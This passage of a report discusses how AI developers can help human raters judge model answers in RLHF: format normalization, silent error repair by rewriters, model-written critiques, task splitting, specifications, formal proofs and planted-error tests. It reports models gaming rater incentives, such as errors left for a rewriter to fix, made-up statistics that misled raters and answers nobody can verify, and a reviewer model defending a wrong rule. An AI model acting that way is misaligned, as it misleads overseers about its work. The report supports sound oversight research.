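Developers can also change what raters see without changing the model. In format normalization, a program or a second model rewrites every answer into one standard form, and raters judge only the rewritten version. If raters see both a dense formula and a list of plain steps as plain steps, they can't favor either answer for its original format. Unlike statistical style control, normalization could also help raters find errors.

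### What raters judge and what training rewards

A developer must first choose which features to standardise. Headings, bold text and spacing are the easiest to change. Changing notation, names or the order of steps takes some understanding of the answer, because these are closer to its content. The facts, calculations and conclusion should stay as they were, even where they are wrong.

Each answer now exists in two versions, so the developer must also decide what to do when a rater approves the rewritten one:

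- Reward the original. Training makes the model's own text more likely, although no rater has seen it.
- Have the model imitate the rewritten version. The rater has seen exactly what the model learns from, but the model is then copying another system's text, whereas reinforcement learning works on answers it wrote itself.

Rewarding the original answer fits more easily into RLHF, but raters who never see its format can't penalise it. The format may then drift for other reasons, as it did when researchers rewarded only correct final answers. Users who receive the original answers would then get hard-to-read text. If they receive the rewritten answers instead, they also get the rewriter's mistakes.

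### From code formatters to free rewriting

Code formatters change an answer less than other rewriting methods do. A formatter breaks a program into its grammatical parts and prints it again using fixed rules for indentation, spacing and line length. The new version behaves the same when it runs, so it passes or fails the same tests and keeps any bugs. Black, a popular formatter for Python, checks this by comparing the grammatical structure of the two versions.

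The drawback of this safety is that formatters leave in place most of what misled readers in the earlier experiments. They don't rename a function called "twice" that doesn't double anything, or simplify nested loops. Black would even keep a single blank line inside a loop, the kind that made many readers think the loop had ended.

Templates go further by sorting an answer's content into fixed fields. *SGHA* (2026), a system for finding research problems, converts proposals from different methods into a common packet before AI judges compare them. The packet has fields such as the problem statement, the evaluation plan and the risks. If a method produced nothing for a field, the packet marks it as not provided, and nobody fills it in later.

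That rule could help raters notice omissions. A proof template, for example, might have a field for the reason behind each step. An empty field beside the hardest step would show raters the kind of gap that referees kept finding in AI-written proofs. But a rewriter that filled the field with a plausible reason would hide the gap.

A language model can rewrite the whole answer, including its wording. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) does this to sentences from peer reviews, at two strengths, to remove signs of whether a person or an AI wrote them. The milder version keeps the criticism but drops the first person, abbreviations, emphatic adjectives and hedges. The stronger version reduces each sentence to a neutral statement of 12 to 18 words, so advice to add an experiment becomes a statement that the reviewed paper lacks it.

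Removing hedges can change whether an answer is correct. If a bridge opened in 1891, "The bridge probably opened in 1890" may still be a fair summary of the evidence, but "The bridge opened in 1890" is false.

### Correct exactly when the original is

Raters' verdicts on rewritten answers are valid for the originals only if rewriting preserves correctness. Let N(x) be the rewritten version of an answer x, and let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The requirement is

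C(N(x)) = C(x) for every answer x

A rewriter can make the review unreliable by silently repairing an error or by introducing one. For example, a model might calculate the car's average speed as ½ · 30 + ½ · 60 = 45 km/h. A rewriter able to apply the right method might write instead that the car spends two thirds of its time at 30 km/h and one third at 60, so it averages 40. The rater would rightly approve that text, and training would reward the model that had answered 45.

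The rewriter could introduce an error by misreading the weights in the correct formula, ⅔ · 30 + ⅓ · 60 = 40, as shares of the distance. It would then falsely write that the car covers two thirds of the distance at 30 km/h, and the rater might reject a correct answer.

Rewriting can also move an error to a different step in the reasoning. For example, the rewriter might turn the wrong formula into "The car covers half of the distance at each speed, so it averages 45 km/h." This meets the requirement because the answer is still wrong. But the original relied on a false claim about time, while the new version draws a false conclusion from a true claim about distance. Raters may find one mistake easier to spot than the other.

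Rewriters therefore need testing on wrong answers as well as correct ones. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating reasoning into formal language, likewise extends its definition of a faithful translation to invalid steps. Developers can check rewritten code by running the same tests on both versions, but rewritten prose is harder to check. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) notes that no procedure can decide whether one ordinary-language text supports another, so software can only estimate whether it does.

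### What silent repair costs

Suppose raters approve 48% of wrong answers in their original form and 30% in plain form. These are roughly the rates after and before training in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Attributing the whole difference to format probably overstates the benefit of normalization.

If the rewriter silently repairs a share a of the wrong answers and raters approve all of those, the false positive rate for the originals becomes

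a + (1 − a) × 0.30

At a = 10%, for example, out of every 100 wrong answers, raters approve the 10 that were repaired and 27 of the other 90. The last column of the table shows the results if plain form helps less and raters still approve 40% of the wrong answers written in it.

| Wrong answers silently repaired (a) | False positive rate if plain form alone gives 30% | If plain form alone gives 40% |
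|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40% |
| 5% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 37% | 46% |
| 26% | 48% | 56% |

The benefit disappears when *a* reaches (0.48 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 26%. In the less favourable case, it disappears at about 13%.

Errors that the rewriter introduces mostly raise the false rejection rate. Suppose raters reject 5% of correct answers in plain form, and the rewriter damages 2% of correct answers. Raters who catch 70% of errors would then reject 70% of the damaged answers and 5% of the rest, raising the false rejection rate from 5% to 6.3%.

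Training could also make silent repair more common. In this example, raters always approve an answer if the rewriter repairs its mistake, and approve it 30% of the time if the rewriter leaves the mistake alone. Training therefore rewards the model for making mistakes that the rewriter fixes, such as leaving out a step that the rewriter fills in. A rewriter that passes a test before training may need testing again afterwards.

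### How often rewriters repair errors

The best measurements of silent repair come from transcription and from translation into formal language. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, asked ten open models to transcribe false handwritten equations such as 37 × 9 = 533. A model that writes 37 × 9 = 333 has replaced the student's answer with the right one. On clean images, the models made such repairs in 1.0% to 10.4% of readings. Nine of the ten did so much more often than ordinary digit confusion would predict.

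Newer commercial models also made these repairs on another set of equations, at rates of 3.4% for GPT-6 Luna and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. On photographs of students' solutions, which are harder to read, the open models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings.

When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the open models the same kind of equation as typed text, though, the models repaired at most 0.7%. That is encouraging, because the answers raters judge are usually typed. But turning a formula into sentences takes more than copying. The rewriter must work out what the formula means, which gives it more chances to replace an incorrect formula with the correct one.

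Telling the rewriter not to correct errors helps somewhat. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student wrote 3 + 2 = 6, and GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected this in one of three transcriptions. It stopped once it was instructed not to correct errors. With a similar instruction, the range across the ten models in *DiploMat* fell from 0.9–8.0% to 0.0–6.2%.

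Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also tried showing the models one symbol at a time, to remove the context that leads them to correct digits. Repairs fell sharply, but so did accuracy on true equations, by 24 to 85 points in the models they could compare, because the same context also helps models read the digits.

Translation into Lean provides an estimate for longer reasoning. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, checks them and explains the result in ordinary language. Experts compared the translations with what the students had written:

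| Students' steps | Translated unfaithfully |
|---|---|
| Correct | 18 of 1,038 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 22 of 117 (19%) |

In 12 cases, the tool had corrected a small mistake in an incorrect step, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such a product, so the tool kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, despite instructions to preserve the student's errors. Twelve of 117 is about 10%, the rate that produced a 37% false positive rate in the earlier calculation, though these are steps rather than whole answers. Plain English has no compiler to reject invalid steps, so a rewriter that produces it might make fewer repairs of this kind.

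Only 40 of all 1,155 steps (3.5%) had unfaithful translations, so a developer who checked a random sample would probably be satisfied and miss the problem. To estimate a, developers have to start from answers they know to be wrong and count how many are still wrong after rewriting.

The students could often tell when the tool had changed their meaning. Their judgement matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. But they had written the original steps themselves. A rater would have to compare the rewritten answer with the original, and so would still have to read the unfamiliar format.

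### A translator trained to keep the answer

Kim and Lee built a rewriter to avoid the legibility tax of prover-verifier training. They first trained a solver model solely for correct answers. They then trained a translator model to rewrite the solver's solutions to convince a small verifier while keeping the same final answer. In an adversarial role, the translator received the correct answer and tried to write a convincing solution with a different answer, which gave the verifier harder examples.

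The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers. Even if both changes corrected wrong answers, the translator would have fixed only roughly 0.5% of the solver's wrong answers, far below the 26% at which the benefit disappears.

But Kim and Lee compared only final answers, so a translator can repair flawed reasoning without affecting this figure. In the earlier problem about Shawna's age, a model wrote 3² where the problem called for 3 × 3, and both give 9. A translator that replaced the square with the product would count as faithful. This does no harm if raters judge only the final number, but it hides the error from raters who judge the steps.

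Training a translator to be convincing also carries an obvious risk when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee partly counter this through the reward. For a translation that keeps the solver's answer and scores above average with the verifier, the reward is

(2c − 1) × v

Here c is 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and v is how far the score is above average. With v = 1, a translation of a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a translation of a wrong answer gets −1. Below-average translations always get −2, and v never reaches 2 in the experiment's settings, so the translator does best on wrong answers by being only slightly more convincing than average. The reward discourages the most persuasive versions of a wrong answer, but it doesn't teach the translator to make errors obvious.

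The method also needs known answers for training, and the experiment used small models and mathematics problems. The translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately.

### How judges respond to rewritten answers

Rewriting answers in a standard form did little to help AI judges in one difficult test. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that leading models often scored real students' exam answers differently from human experts. To test whether untidy presentation was the cause, they took 72 answers that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and had a model rewrite them in textbook style. The rewriting model was told to keep every error and omission, and it didn't see the exam problem, which made it harder to supply the right answer.

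The judge still misgraded 64 of the 72 answers (88.9%) by two points or more, and gave only two the exact expert score. The small improvement may not come from the rewriting. The judge had already failed on all 72 answers, so grading the unedited versions again might have improved some scores by chance. The selection also leaves out answers the judge had graded well, which rewriting could have made harder to grade.

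In one case study by Mao and colleagues, the judge found that a student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The judge still gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. A clearer layout couldn't have helped much, because the judge had already found the error and gave too much credit for the work that followed.

The rewriting instructions also show how hard it is to change only the style. They required the model to replace vague expressions with precise ones and to use phrases such as "therefore" and "it follows that". If a vague sentence has a correct reading and an incorrect one, making it precise means choosing between them. Putting "therefore" between two unconnected lines adds the claim that one follows from the other.

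Formatting may affect people's preferences less than AI judges' preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold text) and one in plain prose. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, which is compatible with no preference in a sample this small. Four of five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Removing the formatting would therefore probably change AI judges' preferences more than people's.

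Rewriting can also reduce AI judges' preference for their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), one measure of this bias in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2% after a change of style. The remaining preference may have depended on the content.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) put proposals by people and by an AI system into a standard form before 79 researchers reviewed them. All the proposals followed one template, and a language model then rewrote them in a single style. The first author read every human-written proposal to make sure the rewrite had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

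Checking each rewrite by hand is feasible for 49 human proposals but not for the thousands of answers used to train a reward model. The reviewers saw only rewritten proposals, so the study can't show whether rewriting helped them find flaws.

Zhou and colleagues did count the errors people found, but the language model that generated their interactive presentations received solutions with the faulty step already tagged, which identified the mistake to keep. A rewriter of a model's new answers would have no such tag.

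Nobody seems to have tested raters on a model's own answers before and after normalization, or to have trained a model on raters' preferences between normalized answers and compared it with one trained in the usual way.

### Errors that survive and clues that disappear

Normalization can't fix errors that don't depend on format. The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment output made-up statistics to support wrong answers, and a faithful rewriter would keep them. Similarly, if an answer cites three studies that favour a drug and leaves out five that don't, any faithful version will be just as one-sided. A template could include a field for contrary evidence, but the rewriter would have to do research to fill it in.

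Rewriting can also remove clues that raters use. Before training, the same reading model sometimes contradicted itself, and raters noticed. A rewriter that turned such an argument into a consistent summary would hide a good reason to reject it. It could also hide that an answer is largely gibberish by giving it a sensible meaning that the original never had.

Using one standard form for everyone would make some raters worse at finding errors, because experts may lose a notation they check well, such as the speed formula for people who use weighted averages every day. Developers could choose a form for each group of raters, or show the original next to the rewritten version. Showing both would preserve the clues in the original and help raters notice errors the rewrite had repaired, but raters would have to read two texts in the same few minutes.

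## Checks that do not depend on reading the answer

Some answers stay hard to read after rewriting, and a rater may not have time to compare two versions. The rater can still judge such an answer with help, such as a second model that points out a suspected mistake or software that tests what the answer does. Developers can also change what happens when a rater can't tell whether an answer is right.

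### Critiques written by models

A critique names a suspected flaw, so the rater can check one claim instead of searching the whole answer. For the faulty speed formula, a useful critique would be "The ½s assume equal driving times, but the slower leg takes twice as long." A rater can confirm this from the question alone.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. A rater could confirm this in seconds because the story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve".

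A critique that finds no flaw is weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw, because a model may recognise that an answer is flawed without being able to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to comment on quoted pieces of a program. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only the start of the file's path. The critique explained that a folder with a similar name could get past this check, as "/safedir2" would.

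The human reviewers in this study had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than the model did. Reviewers who started from the model's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did by itself because they deleted some of its comments.

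The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it flagged such an answer, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

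The main drawback of critiques is invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and they don't know which balance is best for RLHF. A rater who can't read an answer will also struggle to dismiss a false criticism of it. Invented bugs could therefore raise the false rejection rate most for correct answers in unfamiliar formats. The researchers didn't train a model on ratings made with critiques, so they could only assume that better bug detection would lead to a better model.

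Later results suggest that people are only moderately good at checking an AI's judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely revised their own ratings, and did so about as often after an incorrect assessment (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

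Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers. The scientists rated 60.0% of the criticisms by a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. Most of these came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long material or exaggerating minor issues. Not knowing the conventions could easily lead an AI reviewer to criticize an unusual but correct answer.

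Using several critics helps, but less than it would if they made independent mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information. This is worrying because referees found that AI-written proofs often left out the hardest steps. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when several systems review the same paper.

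### Splitting a solution into parts

A rater can also receive an answer in parts, each with a stated purpose. The first part of the speed calculation finds the share of time spent at each speed, and the second averages the speeds using those shares. A rater who works out the first part independently gets two thirds and one third, and sees that the ½s in the answer are wrong before looking at the second part.

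In a separate study from their RLHF experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 split faulty programs into smaller functions with descriptions. Software ran the old and new versions on the same test inputs and rejected the new one if any output differed. This guards against silent repair, at least on those inputs. Thirty programmers then tried to fix the programs:

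| Programmers | Fixed in original form | Fixed after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach the same average share of passed tests. The benefit was largest on hard problems and very small on easy ones.

Splitting programs by a simple rule that turned every loop and "if" statement into its own function helped less than Wen and colleagues' method, which used people's earlier repair attempts as examples. When people were shown two ways of splitting a program, they picked the one that would help them more 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-4 with a few examples did so 78.1% of the time. If this holds for raters, developers can't find out which format helps raters find errors by asking which one they find easiest to check.

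The programmers knew that every program needed fixing, so the study doesn't give a false positive rate. It also didn't test the subtle errors people tend to overlook. Splitting answers into parts could also lead raters to reject more correct answers. If a rater wrongly objects to 2% of correct parts and rejects an answer when any part seems wrong, a correct answer in ten parts has an 18% chance of rejection (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming independent mistakes.

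### Tests and specifications from someone else

An executable specification states what an answer must do in a form that software can check. For the averaging program that stops at 99999, it could include the line "If the user types 10, 20 and 99999, the program prints 15." The conventional version passes, and so does the odd version that starts its counter at −1. The odd version that starts its counter at 0 prints 10 and fails. The rater only needs to see the test result.

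Someone other than the model should write the specification, because a model that misunderstands the task can put the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests. Zietsman (2026) tested a related problem, in which an AI reviewer has nothing but the code to go by. In the first of three small experiments, Claude found all five textbook bugs without a specification. The later experiments used programs that broke a rule of some profession. In the third, each of four AI reviewers examined five such programs five times:

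| Rule that the program broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Which medical code may come first | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity charges | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Specifications caught all five bugs. The fuel program used the jet reserve for piston aircraft and vice versa, and Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule in every run. A rater who relied on Claude's review would have had more reason to approve the program.

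The perfect score for specifications means little by itself, because the specifications were written for bugs whose location was already known. Ordinary specifications cover only what their writer thinks of, and raters in the RLHF experiment approved wrong programs that had passed the raters' own tests. Zietsman also tested only AI reviewers, but the experiments show that a second model can't be relied on to supply a missing rule, even if it comes from a different company.

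### Reading what a proof has established

Tests try some inputs, but a machine-checked proof can cover all inputs up to a stated size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No rater could read them, but software can check them, as it does for Lean proofs in mathematics.

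Someone still has to read what Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, when they start from one of 239 specified entry points and receive less than 64 MB of input. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a particular type of chip and operating system.

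The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it fails. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

But a program can give a wrong answer without crashing, as the averaging program does when it prints 10 instead of 15. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break implicit rules about how software should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Tolmach and Klaus similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

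A rater needs to see what property was proved, in words they understand, next to the user's question. The label "formally verified" isn't enough, because people use it for many different things, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

### When there is nothing to test

Research proposals can't be checked by running a test. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written proposals, and built 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly favoured one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

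These figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would work. One reader of *TASTE* estimated in a comment that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Models do much better when they can see measured results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments, see the outcomes and design the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. Designing experiments is a different task from comparing proposals, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. But a rater who can't judge a proposal shouldn't treat a model's opinion of it as conclusive.

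### An "I could not verify this" option

Raters who run out of time often have to guess. Developers could let them choose "I could not verify this" instead, and give the model no reward when they do.

In the earlier invented example, raters who rejected answers they were unsure about approved 47% of answers in the unfamiliar format and 69% in the familiar one. If they choose the new option instead of rejecting out of doubt, approval stays at 47%, and training still pushes the model away from the unfamiliar format. In that format, 21 of the 60 correct answers would earn no reward, compared with 3 in the familiar one. The model could stop using a notation that specialists find useful, because most raters can't check it.

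The option also mustn't pay better than a rejection. Suppose approval earns 1 point, rejection costs 1 point and "could not verify" earns 0. With the error rates from the example, an answer in the familiar format that has a probability p of being correct earns on average

p(0.95 − 0.05) + (1 − p)(0.30 − 0.70) = 1.3p − 0.4

This is negative when p is below about 31%. On questions that hard, the model would do better by giving an answer nobody can verify. If rejection also earns 0, this incentive disappears.

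No published study seems to have trained a model with such an option, but the CriticGPT study provides some evidence of how people might use it. Its reviewers declined only 4% of the tasks, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. They rarely declined because a program was too difficult, although they missed many bugs.

Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgements they reported strong confidence in. Estimated agreement rose from 53% to 68%. That supports separating confident judgements from doubtful ones, though some of the gain may come from the discussion. Separating them can't help when raters are confident and wrong, which RLHF made more common in the reading experiment.

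### More time or a specialist

Developers could send answers in unfamiliar formats to a specialist, or give the first rater more time. Either option protects correct but unusual answers better than withholding the reward, but takes much longer. Rating 100 answers at five minutes each takes 500 minutes. Sending ten of them to a specialist for 50 minutes each would double the total.

Extra time alone may help less than expected, as the 50-minute code reviews suggest. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' missed bugs mainly to shorter reviews with fewer comments, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A specialist could fill the gaps in knowledge but would also need practice with the format, since experienced programmers in the early studies lost their advantage when code broke convention.

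Sending answers to specialists based on format seems to be only a proposal so far. It also requires someone to notice that a format is unfamiliar to a particular rater. Raters could signal this by choosing the "could not verify" option, and the model's reward would then be delayed until the specialist gave a verdict.

### Planted errors as a test of raters

Developers can plant known errors to find out which formats a rater checks badly. They would write each faulty answer in several formats and show each rater only one version, mixed in with correct answers. From the verdicts, they can calculate how often each rater approves faulty answers and rejects correct ones in each format. Developers need both rates to estimate a model's true accuracy from its approval rate.

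Planting errors is an established way to test people, and *EduPanel* and the CriticGPT study both did it. Lim et al. and Zhou et al. also compared how often groups of people found planted errors in different formats. Measuring how well each rater finds errors in each format, and using the results to decide who checks what, seems to be untested.

Estimating each rater's false positive rate from planted errors would take a lot of rating time. If a rater approves 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Narrowing it to about 10 percentage points either way takes roughly 80 planted errors per format. For three formats at five minutes per answer, that is 20 hours for each rater, not counting time spent on correct answers. Developers could save time by pooling results from raters with similar backgrounds, though this would hide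 differences within each group.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make. In the CriticGPT study, people inserted bugs that were more severe and harder to spot than the natural bugs raters had caught. But natural bugs that someone has caught are probably easier to spot than those everyone missed, so neither set gives the exact rate at which raters miss errors in real answers. Developers also have to keep answers with planted errors out of the training data, because a rater who approves one would otherwise teach the model the error.
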